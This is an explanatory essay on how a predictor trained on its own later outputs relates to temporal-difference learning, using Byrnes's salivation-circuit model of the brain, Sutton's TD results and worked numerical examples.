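# Predictors trained on their own later outputs: from innate labels to temporal-difference critics

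## Labels, rewards and value functions

In machine learning, and in some theories of the brain, a predictor is a system that learns to produce a signal ahead of the event that would otherwise trigger it. For example, people salivate when food is in their mouth, without having to learn to. But someone who reaches for a cracker starts to salivate while it is still in their hand, and this earlier response must be learned, because genes don't specify what a cracker is. Somewhere in the brain, a predictor has linked the sight of the packet, the movement of the arm and the intention to eat with food reaching the tongue a moment later.

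A supervised learning system receives the right answer after each attempt, while a reinforcement learning system chooses actions and receives rewards. Anticipatory salivation looks like plain supervised learning, but a small change in where the right answer comes from can turn the same predictor into a standard component of reinforcement learning.

### Learning from a label

The predictor's context is everything that reaches it at a given moment, here the sight of the cracker, the feel of the moving arm and the thought of eating. Its output is the number it produces in response, in this case a strength of salivation between 0 and 1. A fraction of a second later the food arrives, the innate reaction switches on at full strength, and a copy of that signal travels back to the predictor as a label, a record of what the output should have been. The target is the number that a learning rule moves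 the output towards. With the cracker, label and target are the same number, but a target can also come from somewhere else, so the two need separate names.

The error is the target minus the output, and the learning rate is the fraction of the error that one update removes:

new output = old output + learning rate × (target − old output)

Suppose the predictor's output at the sight of the cracker is 0.2, the label is 1, and the learning rate is 0.25. The error is 0.8, so the output rises by a quarter of that, to 0.4, the next time the same context occurs. Another cracker, again with a label of 1, raises it to 0.55. The steps get smaller as the output nears 1 because the error shrinks.

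In practice, no context ever repeats exactly, so a predictor cannot keep one number per situation. Instead, it keeps an adjustable weight for each feature of the context, and in the simplest version its output is the sum of the weights of the features present. Suppose "cracker in hand" and "sitting at the kitchen table" each have a weight of 0.1, which gives the same starting output of 0.2. The learning rule now adds a share of the error to the weight of every feature that was present. If that share is one eighth, each weight rises by 0.1 and the output again goes to 0.4. At this point the table feature has the same weight as the cracker feature. Then the person sits down at the table to read a letter, with nothing to eat. The label is 0 and the output is 0.2, so the update slightly lowers the table's weight and leaves the cracker's unchanged. Over weeks of meals and letters, the table's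 weight falls toward zero. A designer can therefore give such a predictor a lot of irrelevant context, because training reduces the weights of useless features.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose account of the brain includes the salivation circuit, gives a commercial example of the same logic in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. An engineer at a restaurant chain has to predict sales at possible new sites. The context is data such as local unemployment, restaurant ratings and grocery prices. The labels are the sales of existing restaurants, and training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match them.

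Timing matters more for the cracker than for the restaurants. The label arrives after the output it corrects, so the learning rule has to pair the label with the context from, say, 0.3 seconds earlier. This interval, the time shift (δ), makes the output a prediction. A predictor trained to match the label at the same instant would only copy the innate reaction.

Labels also vary. If the person eats four crackers out of five and drops the fifth, the label is 1 four times and 0 once. The output then hovers around 0.8, where four upward errors of 0.2 cancel one downward error of 0.8. A supervised predictor of this kind therefore learns the average label for its context. The label, here an amount of saliva, need not be good or bad for anyone.

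### Rewards and what follows them

A reward, by contrast, is a grade for what the learner did. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab give the example of a robot that has to clear a room, whose reward can simply be the number of objects it has put away. This number is easy to compute but gives the robot less information than a label, which would specify the movement it should have made. With only the count, the robot has to find better movements by trial. The same notes list food, sex, drugs and music among the things that activate the brain's reward circuits in animals.

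Rewards come one after another, and an agent that cared only about the next one would never study for an exam. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in a form equivalent to

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Textbooks call γ the discount factor; "continuation weight" is a more general name, since the same number can fix how much a later prediction counts towards an earlier one. Take a student for whom two evenings of revision are worth −1 each and the exam result +10. With γ at 0.9 the return from starting to revise is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1, or 6.2. With γ at 0 it is −1, and the books stay shut. Barto gives a modest reason for discounting at all: it is mathematically the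 simplest way to handle an interaction that may go on without limit.

The return depends on how the agent behaves. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, which can be deterministic or partly random. For example, a commuter's policy might be to walk when it is dry and take the bus when it rains.

A critic, or learned value function, is a learned estimate of the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. A commuter has something like one. After ten minutes at a stop with no bus in sight, the commuter's estimate of how the morning will go has already dropped, although nothing bad has happened yet. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward from value using a puzzle about a car in a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so the car must first roll back up the opposite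 slope to gather speed. The reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the goal, with no discounting. Because this reward is the same everywhere short of the goal, it gives no guidance about where the car should be. The value does, because it estimates the number of steps remaining, with a minus sign. The return is −40 from a position forty steps short of the goal and −10 from one ten steps short. A car high on the wrong slope can therefore have a better value than a car at rest in the valley, even though it is farther from the goal.

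In the valley example, the designer wrote the reward in one line, but often nobody can do that. No short formula captures whether an answer to a medical question is helpful, so engineers train a reward model, a learned function that stands in for the reward. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for adjusting language models. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) summarises how engineers infer a reward model from people's preference judgements and then use it to fine-tune a network that has already had its main training.

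A baking contest can illustrate the difference between a reward model and a critic. An apprentice judge who tastes hundreds of cakes and sees the head judge's score for each eventually learns to score new cakes alone, as a reward model does. A parent in the audience who watches a contestant crack eggs into the bowl and estimates the contestant's final score is acting as a critic. The apprentice needs only the cake, but the parent needs to know something about the baker, because different bakers get different scores from the same half-mixed batter.

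The salivation predictor doesn't fit well into the usual distinction between reward models and critics, though most engineers can use that distinction without trouble. A reward model estimates how good an outcome is, while a critic estimates how well things will go from here. The salivation predictor is trained like a reward model, since its labels come from a source outside the predictor. Like a critic, it predicts what comes next, if only a fraction of a second ahead. But unlike either, it doesn't estimate how good or bad anything is.

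### Where a brain could get its labels

The restaurant chain's accounts provide its labels. For the cracker, something inside the head has to supply them, and it can't depend on having learned what a cracker is. Byrnes proposes that the brain has two parts. His series of posts, which he began in 2022 and has since revised, is also available as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Its abstract describes a brain that combines large-scale learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes.

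Byrnes's learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which together make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The striatum and amygdala are both deep in the forebrain; the striatum has a large part in learning from reward, and the amygdala in fear. Byrnes holds that all these regions "learn from scratch", meaning that early in life their outputs are no more useful to the animal than noise, and they become useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. They are not blank slates in his account, because the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, though not the content that is learned.

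The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares it to what programmers call business logic, such as the code in a tax program that attaches a particular form for a particular state. Evolution added similar rules one by one, such as shivering when cold or contracting certain muscles to vomit. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run. Such circuits also send training signals to the learning subsystem, both rewards and more specific labels, which is why Byrnes chose the word "steering".

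The learning and steering subsystems each have their own sensory processing. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure, and Byrnes argues that this duplication is good design. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will come to respond to a swooping bird, so it cannot wire those neurons to an escape reaction. An innate trigger for that reaction therefore requires a detector that is also innate. The same reasoning explains the cracker example. The steering subsystem can detect salt and starch on the tongue but has no representation of a packet of crackers. The learning subsystem can represent the packet but has no inborn connection to the salivary glands. A predictor that takes learned context as its input and an innate reaction as its label supplies the missing connection.

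All this is a hypothesis, and it is hard to tell how widely neuroscientists accept it. Byrnes reports that few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference, the veteran suggested a book about 25 years old. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, at least for the cortex. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, as opponents, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex.

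Newborns offer a test of this view, which implies that every useful thing they do without having learned it comes from the steering subsystem. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But he concedes that such evidence is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Some evidence from animals also challenges the view. Neurons in the visual cortex can respond selectively to edges at particular angles even when the animal has never seen anything, which suggests that some wiring precedes experience. A defender can reasonably reply that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina provide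 training data before the eyes open, but this makes the hypothesis harder to test.

The most visible support from within neuroscience comes from Chen and Macosko, who adopt the division and both of its names in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They cite atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by gene activity. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but largely repeat the same types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem pack many distinct types into far less space. This is what one would expect if one side runs a few general learning algorithms at scale and the other stores hundreds of special-purpose rules. The atlases are weaker evidence on learning from scratch, because a count of cell types does not show whether the connections between them start out random. The support is also not quite independent, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes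 for the idea and for help with the writing. Adam Marblestone, in a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, relies partly on an earlier atlas from Chen's group but still calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

The salivation predictor depends on only a small part of the theory. It needs labels from a source outside itself and context detailed enough to distinguish crackers from letters. If the cortex turned out to be partly wired at birth, the predictor's initial outputs would be better, but its update rule would be the same.

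Food reaches the mouth only now and then, so the innate side of Byrnes's circuit often has no label to supply. When it has none, it returns the predictor's own current output as the training signal. This raises the questions of when a predictor trained on labels becomes a critic, and whether that makes the reward model and the critic the same kind of thing, differing only in how their targets are formed.

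## Training a predictor on its own later output

### The reach of a short-term predictor

Byrnes calls the basic salivation circuit a short-term predictor. Write P(c) for its output in context c, and y for the label that arrives one time shift later. With α for the learning rate and an arrow for "becomes", the learning rule from the cracker example reads

P(c) ← P(c) + α × [y − P(c)]

A time shift of 0.3 seconds, Byrnes's illustrative figure, is long enough for a flinch, because a golfer who hears "Fore!" only has to shut her eyes tightly a moment before the ball lands.

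Digestion needs more than 0.3 seconds' notice. Suppose someone thinks about lunch throughout a ten-minute bus ride to lunch, so the context hardly changes. Suppose also that the innate circuit sends a label every 0.3 seconds, 0 while the mouth is empty and 1 when food arrives. The predictor receives 1,999 labels of 0 and a single 1, and its output settles at their average, about 0.0005. This accurately estimates the chance that food will arrive in the next 0.3 seconds, but it is useless for preparing to digest a meal.

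A longer time shift would not help much, because digestion requires a prediction of the next meal, whenever it comes. With a ten-minute shift, the output at the bus stop would be about right, but the output at the restaurant table would predict a moment when the plate is already empty. The circuit would also have to store ten minutes of context to correct the right connections.

### Override and deferral

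Byrnes keeps the predictor as it is and changes the signal that trains it. He describes the arrangement for digestive enzymes, but saliva works the same way. The innate circuit contains a switch with two settings, override and deferral. In override, the circuit ignores the predictor's output and supplies a label, which is high when food is in the mouth and 0 when the glands have been working for a long time and no food has come. Otherwise the switch is set to deferral, and the circuit sends the predictor's current output both to the glands and back to the predictor as its training signal. During deferral, the prediction therefore causes what it predicts, which is why a person holding a cracker salivates.

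Let g be 1 in override and 0 in deferral, and let c′ be the context one time shift after c. The signal that comes back at the later moment, and serves as the target for P(c), is

target = g × y + (1 − g) × P(c′)

Putting this target into the learning rule gives

P(c) ← P(c) + α × [g × y + (1 − g) × P(c′) − P(c)]

On the bus, the innate circuit now defers 1,999 times. The context stays the same, so each later output equals the earlier one, the error is zero, and the predictor doesn't change. When food arrives, the label of 1 raises the output. Over repeated lunches, the output approaches 1 for the whole ride, since the same context produces the same output throughout. This improvement comes entirely from treating an empty mouth as no label instead of a label of 0.

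Byrnes calls this a toy model and says he worked through it in his head without simulating it. He also doubts that a brain has an all-or-nothing switch, and expects something closer to a weighted average. The formula already allows for this, since setting g to 0.3 makes the target 30% label and 70% later output.

### The match with temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard rule for training a critic one step at a time. Write V(s) for the critic's estimate in situation s, s′ for the next situation, and r for the reward that comes in between. The rule is

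V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

This is one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning. It moves each estimate towards the reward plus a weighted copy of the next estimate. The circuit's update has the same shape, and every term has a counterpart:

| Term in the salivation circuit | Term in one-step TD learning |
|---|---|
| context c, then c′ | situation s, then s′ |
| output P(c) | estimate V(s) |
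| g × y, the label if there is one | reward r |
| 1 − g | continuation weight γ |

A short-term predictor with a deferral switch is exactly equivalent to a TD learner with reward g × y and continuation weight 1 − g.

In most textbook problems, the continuation weight is a constant such as 0.9, but here it is 1 throughout deferral and drops to 0 at each override. Something similar happens in textbook problems at the end of a game, when there is no next position and the later estimate drops out of the target. For the predictor, every override works like the end of a game, even though the person keeps chewing. A textbook critic would also add up any rewards that came after the first.

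The salivation predictor can be a TD learner without being a critic, because the rule does not require r to be a reward. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) uses "cumulant" for any quantity that takes the reward's place in the equation. In *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015), the predictions are about what an agent will observe if it makes a particular series of moves.

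If the label measures how well things are going, the same circuit becomes a kind of critic. Byrnes's example is a person who is cold downstairs and thinks of a sweater upstairs. The comfort of putting it on supplies a positive label. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, so the innate circuit defers to the predictor, whose positive output keeps the person climbing. This critic estimates the next innate label, which is not always the same as the return.

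*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) made TD learning a subject of its own. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already adjusted its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of the next. But researchers had studied such rules only as parts of larger systems, and Sutton complained that nobody understood why they worked. He separated the rule from those systems and treated it as a way to predict any event, whether or not the event mattered to anyone.

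Sutton's example is a forecaster who says each day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. She gives a 50 per cent chance on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. Ordinary supervised learning corrects all of the week's forecasts on Saturday, using the actual weather. A temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

Sutton also explained that a TD method does exactly what a supervised one does if everything that bears on a prediction's correctness arrives at once, because there is then no intermediate prediction to learn from. This is the case for the short-term predictor when a label follows every output. But if the label is deferred, many steps separate it from the prediction.

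The mathematics makes the relation plain. Sutton considers a series of observations that ends in a single outcome z, with P₁, P₂ and so on for the successive predictions. The supervised rule changes the weights in proportion to

(z − Pₜ) × (the effect of each weight on Pₜ)

and the simplest TD rule in proportion to

(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (the effect of each weight on Pₜ)

For a predictor that adds up the weights of the features present, the effect is 1 for "cracker in hand" when there is a cracker and 0 when there isn't. The two formulas differ only in that the next prediction replaces the outcome. Sutton described them as "the same learning mechanism, but with different errors." His series has one outcome, at the end, and the salivation circuit works the same way between overrides.

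### What the outputs settle at

It is not obvious that a predictor can learn anything true by training on its own later outputs. Sutton used the word "bootstrapping" for learning based mostly on what has already been learned, and he thought it made such methods hard to trust. But for a simple version of the salivation circuit, a short proof shows what the outputs must be once they stop changing.

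In the tabular case, the predictor keeps a separate number for each of a finite list of contexts. The proof assumes that what happens next depends only on the present context, not on earlier ones. It also assumes that a label eventually arrives with probability 1, and that the predictor's outputs don't affect the timing or size of the labels.

Let q(i, j) be the probability that, one time shift after context i, the innate circuit defers and the new context is j. Let h(i) be the average contribution from labels at that moment, that is, the probability of an override times the average label when one occurs. Learning comes to rest, on average, when the average error in every context is zero:

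P(i) = h(i) + Σⱼ q(i, j) × P(j)

Now let M(i) be the true expected value of the next label, starting from context i. Either the label comes at the next moment, or it doesn't and the person is in some context j, from which the expected next label is M(j). So M obeys the same equation:

M(i) = h(i) + Σⱼ q(i, j) × M(j)

The true expected labels are therefore one place where learning can come to rest. To see that there is no other, let D(i) be the gap P(i) − M(i). Subtracting one equation from the other removes h and leaves

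D(i) = Σⱼ q(i, j) × D(j)

Each gap is a weighted sum of the gaps one step later, with weights that add up to the probability that no label has come by then. Applying this equation k times gives D(i) as a weighted sum of the gaps k steps later, with weights that add up to the probability that no label has come in k steps. That probability shrinks to zero as k grows, and the gaps are bounded because there are finitely many of them. So D(i) is zero for every context, and P(i) equals the expected next label.

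For example, suppose half the tins in a house hold biscuits, which the finder eats, and half hold sewing thread. On a scale where full salivation counts as 10, finding biscuits leads to a label of 10 and finding thread leads to a label of 0. The equations then give 10 for the sight of biscuits, 0 for the sight of thread and 5 for a closed tin, whatever the predictor's initial outputs were.

The equations show which predictions learning can settle on, but not that it reaches them. Sutton proved that it does for predictors that add up weighted features, provided that no context's set of features is a weighted sum of the other contexts' sets. The tabular case meets this condition. With a small enough learning rate and updates after each series of observations, the predictions converge "in expected value" to the expected outcome. The convergence is only in expected value because a single predictor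 with a constant learning rate keeps fluctuating around the right answer, as the cracker predictor did around 0.8.

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) later reached the same equation in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* while working on how to classify a text before it ends, for example judging from its first few words whether a film review is favourable. In the tabular case, their training method amounts to repeating the update P ← QP + R, where P holds the predicted class probabilities for each unfinished state, Q the probabilities of moving from one unfinished state to another, and R the probabilities of ending in each class. They prove that repeating the update converges to the true class probabilities from any starting probabilities.

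*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) fixes the value at the end of the text and works backwards, defining each earlier output as the best guess, by squared error, at the next one. Every output then equals the expected final value given the text so far. The proof lets the context be the whole history, so nothing relevant is left out. But it also assumes that each later output is already correct when the earlier one is computed, which isn't guaranteed when a predictor learns all its outputs at once.

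The proof needs each of its assumptions. If some group of contexts never leads to a label, the weights there always add up to 1, and any constant output satisfies the equation. If the context leaves out something relevant, the outputs can settle on the wrong values. In Sutton's example, a game position usually leads to defeat, but the player always wins when one particular unfamiliar position comes before it. The TD rule compares the unfamiliar position only with the bad one that follows, so it rates the unfamiliar position as nearly lost. A method that trained on the game's result would rate it correctly.

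Byrnes's own circuit violates the assumption that labels arrive independently of the predictor's output. The label of 0 comes only after a long stretch of salivation without food. If the predictor's output stays low between meals, that label never arrives and the next label is almost always food, so the expected next label depends partly on what the predictor does. "It predicts the next label" is therefore an approximation for Byrnes's circuit, though it is exact for a simplified circuit in which the output doesn't affect when labels arrive.

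### Three passes through a chain

A chain of three contexts illustrates the rule. Context A always leads to B, B leads to C, and a label of 10 follows C. All outputs start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

On the first pass, the target for A is B's output and the target for B is C's output, both of which are 0. Only C has a label, and its output rises halfway to 10. On the second pass, C's output of 5 becomes the target for B, which rises to 2.5, while C rises to 7.5. On the third pass, A moves for the first time, halfway to B's 2.5, and B rises from 2.5 to 5, halfway to C's 7.5.

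The alternative is a Monte Carlo target, which uses only later outcomes and none of the learner's own estimates. In this example, the target is 10 for A, B and C on every pass.

| Pass | A, trained on B's output | B, trained on C's output | C, trained on the label | A, B and C with Monte Carlo targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
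| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

After ten passes, the TD outputs are 9.45, 9.89 and 9.99, and the Monte Carlo outputs are all 9.99. Both methods are approaching 10, but the TD outputs lag because the label's influence moves back only one context per pass.

This evidence favors Monte Carlo targets. Using them seems to require the learner to remember A and B until the label comes, which on the bus would mean remembering 2,000 contexts, but Sutton found a way to avoid this. The error of an early forecast equals the sum of the changes that follow it. If a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, and it rains, Monday's error of 50 points is the 25-point change by Tuesday plus the 25-point change after that. A learner can therefore use each change as it happens to adjust the weights of all the features that were present earlier, keeping one running total for each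 weight. For predictors that add up weighted features, the total weight changes over a series are exactly those of the supervised rule. So limited memory would not force a brain to use deferral.

The stronger case for TD targets is that outcomes are noisy, which doesn't show in the chain example because its outcome is always 10. Suppose a backgammon player reaches a position she has never seen, moves from there into one that she knows is lost nine times out of ten, and then wins by luck. A Monte Carlo target would mark the new position as a win. The TD target would mark it as a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is the better estimate if the familiar position's rating is right and how she reached that position doesn't affect her chances. The TD target would also have been better if she had lost. Sutton, who uses this example, points out that the later dice rolls don't affect the familiar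 position's rating.

Sutton tested the idea on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five positions and moves left or right with equal chance until it leaves at one end. The learner has to estimate the chance that it leaves on the right, and the correct answers run from 1/6 to 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared learning rules that differ in a parameter λ. At 0, the target for each output is the next output alone, and at 1, the rule is the supervised one with Monte Carlo targets. When he presented each training set repeatedly until the outputs stopped changing, the error was lowest at 0 and highest at 1. When he presented each set only once, the best value was around 0.3, because at 0 the effect of an outcome travels back too slowly. A value of 1 was still the worst, even at its best learning rate.

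The TD outputs do better on new walks because they match the most likely process behind the ten training walks. The supervised rule gives the smallest possible error on those ten walks, but its outputs fit their chance features too closely.

Maystre and colleagues adapt an example that shows how large the advantage can get. Each layer has W states, and every state leads with equal probability to every state in the next layer. The last layer ends in a fair coin toss, so the right prediction is always one half. In their simulations, about 20 sequences start from each state in the first layer. Direct estimation for one of those states uses only the coin tosses that end its own 20 or so sequences. The TD estimate also uses sequences that started elsewhere and passed through the same later states. As the amount of data grows, its expected squared error becomes W times smaller than that of direct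 estimation. The chain from A to C doesn't have this advantage because no other paths cross it.

*Temporal-Difference Networks* describes a related case, in which an agent learns to predict what follows a move to the left and then one to the right. With Monte Carlo learning, the agent must make exactly those two moves in that order, whereas a TD learner can build the two-step prediction from one-step predictions it has already learned.

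### Why the target must come from a later moment

If the time shift is zero, the circuit learns nothing in deferral, because the target for P(c) is P(c) itself and the error is zero whatever the output. With a positive shift, the error is P(c′) − P(c), the change in the prediction over that time. It can differ from zero only if the context has changed, for example because the lid has come off the tin.

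A predictor can learn from changes in its predictions because the later context usually contains more information. On Tuesday the forecaster has both Monday's and Tuesday's observations. If her forecasts for Saturday rise by an average of ten points after days like Monday, then her forecasts on those days were ten points too low, and she could have known it. Individual forecasts can still rise or fall, but if they are right, the changes average zero. Maystre and colleagues call this temporal consistency, and they train their classifier to reduce departures from it. They point out that an early prediction has to allow both for how the rest of the sequence will unfold and for uncertainty about the label once the sequence is complete. The next prediction has slightly less of the sequence left to predict.

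In some systems, the later output has an advantage over the earlier one because it is based on more processing of the same input. *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss* (2021) applies the same rule to a network that makes a series of guesses about one still picture as information passes through its layers. Later guesses serve as targets for earlier ones, and the target for the last guess is the picture's correct class.

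This method needs labels. If the 10 never came at the end of the chain, the predictions for A, B and C would agree with each other but stay at 0 forever. Deferral spreads information from the labels between contexts but adds no new information about food.

Pseudo-labelling is another well-known machine learning method in which a system's own outputs replace missing labels. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and 100,000 unlabelled ones. She trains a classifier on the labelled photographs, runs it on the others, and then uses its guesses as labels for more training.

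In the simplest form of pseudo-labelling, a classifier's guess about a photograph becomes the training target for its output on the same photograph. If the classifier gives 0.8 for "cat" and the engineer uses 0.8 as the target, the error is zero and the classifier doesn't change, just as in the circuit with no time shift. So she rounds the target up to 1, which produces an error of 0.2 but adds no information about the animal. If the photograph shows a dog, training raises the score for the wrong label. Pseudo-labelling can still help when the classes form well-separated groups. Engineers improve it by keeping only the most confident guesses, or by cropping and distorting the picture between the guess and the training step, but its success depends on the first guesses being mostly right.

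Deferral uses the later output as a target without rounding it. If a closed tin holds biscuits half the time and thread the other half, the output for the closed tin settles at 5 and does not drift to 0 or 10. Every stretch of deferral in the proof also ends in a real label, which pseudo-labelled photographs may never receive. A wrong output at B will distort the output at A for a while, but the label keeps correcting the output at C, which in turn keeps correcting the output at B.

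The classifier of Maystre and colleagues learns from its own class probabilities, as in pseudo-labelling. As in the salivation circuit, these come from a later step, here one word further on in the text, and are not rounded. On four standard sets of texts, models trained this way classified both partial and complete texts more accurately than models trained with the final label as the target at every word. With OPT, a family of language models, the gain was about as large as that from using a base model ten times the size.

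### Why the target stays fixed during the update

The circuit's learning rule moves P(c) towards P(c′) and treats P(c′) as fixed. Byrnes's circuit does this by design, because the current signal corrects the connections that produced the output 0.3 seconds ago, and no signal runs the other way. In software, this is easy to get wrong. If an engineer writes a program to minimize the squared difference between two successive outputs, it will change both, because moving the later output towards the earlier one reduces the difference just as well as the reverse.

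On the second pass through the chain, for instance, the output is 5 at C and 0 at B. Adjusting both outputs would pull C's down towards B's, even though C has just learned from a real label and B has learned nothing yet. The chain would still recover after enough passes, because the gaps disappear only when every output is 10.

In the biscuit tin example, a program that can adjust both the earlier and the later output would not recover the correct outputs, which are 5 for the closed tin, 10 for biscuits and 0 for thread. With the correct outputs, opening a tin produces one jump of 5, and a squared gap of 25. If the outputs are instead 5, 7.5 and 2.5, the tin with biscuits produces a jump from 5 to 7.5 and another from 7.5 to the label of 10, and the squared gaps add up to only 12.5. The tin with thread gives the same total. These wrong outputs minimize the average total, because splitting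 one jump into two equal smaller ones reduces the sum of the squares. Someone who sees biscuits she is certain to eat would then salivate at three-quarters strength, because a moment earlier she did not know what was in the tin.

Nikulkov derives the general result that when a program minimises all the squared differences together, each prediction settles midway between the previous prediction and the expected next one, as 7.5 lies midway between 5 and 10. The previous prediction then determines half of the output, which no longer estimates what is coming. His remedy is a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the later output as a constant when it works out how to change the weights. He uses it in training reward models, where leaving it out of a related part of the training made the scores for complete responses deteriorate sooner.

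The problem comes from squaring each jump separately. The output after seeing the contents is 10 for half the tins and 0 for the other half, so it averages 5, which matches the output for a closed tin. A program that averaged the jumps over all possible next contexts before squaring would find no error in the correct outputs, even if it adjusted both the earlier and later outputs. But a learner that opens one tin at a time sees only one of those contexts each time.

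Le Lan and colleagues analyse this averaged version, known as the residual gradient method, in networks that also learn their own features. A network with room for only a few features generally learns different ones under TD learning, residual gradient and Monte Carlo targets, so the stop-gradient affects what the network learns. With the stop-gradient, training is generally not gradient descent on any fixed measure of error, because the targets change as the weights change. The usual proofs that training converges therefore do not apply. In their example, three situations follow one another in a circle and the network has room for two features, which keep rotating under TD learning instead of converging.

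Engineers can keep the targets fixed for longer than a single update. Maystre and colleagues freeze a complete copy of the classifier, train a new classifier to fit the copy's predictions as well as it can, and then freeze the new one for the next round. Because the targets don't change within a round, the training is ordinary supervised learning, with the frozen copy's outputs in place of the missing labels.

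## Predicting the next label or the sum of future rewards

The salivation circuit's outputs settle at the expected next label, whenever that label comes, while a textbook critic's settle at the expected sum of all later rewards, usually discounted. The difference hardly matters for saliva, because the glands only have to be ready for the next mouthful. It matters when the label measures how well things are going, as with the sweater upstairs, because the prediction influences what a person does.

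### One street, two predictions

Suppose someone walks down a street where two bakeries hand out free samples. The first sample leads to a label of 3, the second to a label of 5, and no more labels follow. Before the first bakery, a next-label predictor that has learned the route outputs 3, while a critic that sums future rewards without discounting outputs 8. Once the person has eaten the first sample and is walking to the second, both output 5.

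The 3 and the 8 differ because the innate circuit overrides at the first bakery, so the target for the top of the street is 3 and excludes the output of 5 for the rest of the walk. A summing critic adds the two, which gives 8 without discounting, or 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 if each stretch of street counts as one step and γ is 0.9.

Whether the person follows the next-label prediction or the sum can change what they do. If a parallel street has a single bakery whose sample leads to a label of 4, the person takes that street when following the next-label prediction but not when following the sum.

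The two predictions agree when there is only one label, it comes at the end, and γ is 1. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go. Its only reward came at the end of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From a position that leads to a win seven times out of ten, the expected next label is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and so is the expected sum. The two versions differ only on the earlier moves, which have a reward of 0 in the summing version and no label in the switch version.

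### How each can imitate the other

Byrnes remarks that the switch and the sum can imitate each other if the reward may depend on the prediction. The algebra is short. A summing critic with γ = 1 has the target r + P(c′). Give it the reward

r = g × (y − P(c′))

where g is again 1 in override and 0 in deferral. Its target becomes

g × (y − P(c′)) + P(c′) = g × y + (1 − g) × P(c′)

which is the switch's target. For the other direction, take a switch that overrides at every step, so that g is always 1 and the target is simply the label. If the innate circuit supplies the label

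y = r + γ × P(c′)

then the switch has the textbook critic's target.

On the street with two bakeries, the first formula gives the summing critic a reward of 3 − 5, or −2, for the first sample. The critic adds the 5 it predicts for the second sample to get 3, the same value as the switch. The first sample counts as a negative reward, even though it is pleasant, because a better one is coming. Early in training, when the output for the second stretch is still 0, the same sample counts as a reward of 3.

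Textbook rewards, by contrast, don't change as the critic trains. A chess program's evaluation of a position changes during training, but the value of a win stays the same. For a given policy, the return from a position is therefore fixed, and an engineer can check the critic against it. If the reward contains P(c′), the return changes whenever the critic does, so the critic is partly learning to predict its own output.

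The imitation is also not very informative, because it works for any target. If we define the reward as the target minus γP(c′), the result is a "summing critic" with exactly that target. So the claim that brains learn a sum of future rewards has content only if something other than the prediction determines the rewards.

Brains may not strictly meet that condition. A program playing Atari games can take its reward from the game's score, but Byrnes points out that a brain has to work out its rewards from its own internal signals, and some of these may be predictions. Someone alone in bed can remember a joke and laugh, and the laughter is pleasant although nothing has happened in the room. In Byrnes's account, predictions of bodily arousal and calm help to trigger the laughter, which then overrides the separate prediction of how well things are going. This is less circular than the reward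 in the formula, because the label depends on other predictors and not directly on the output it trains.

### General value functions

The switch doesn't need a peculiar reward if the continuation weight can vary, because a weight of 0 at each override removes P(c′) from the target. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) allows the weight to vary in its definition of a general value function, which is the expected total of a chosen signal up to a chosen stopping point. Defining one means choosing a policy, a signal r that counts at every step, a final signal z that counts only on stopping, and a continuation weight γ for each situation. Sutton and colleagues treat γ as the probability of continuing, so on arrival in a situation the prediction stops with probability 1 − γ. A constant γ of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, which gives the same expected total as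 ordinary discounting.

The one-step target for such a prediction is

r + (1 − γ) × z + γ × P(c′)

This is the switch's target when r = 0, z = y and γ = 1 − g, and the textbook critic's target when z = 0 and γ is constant. Other choices give predictions unrelated to reward.

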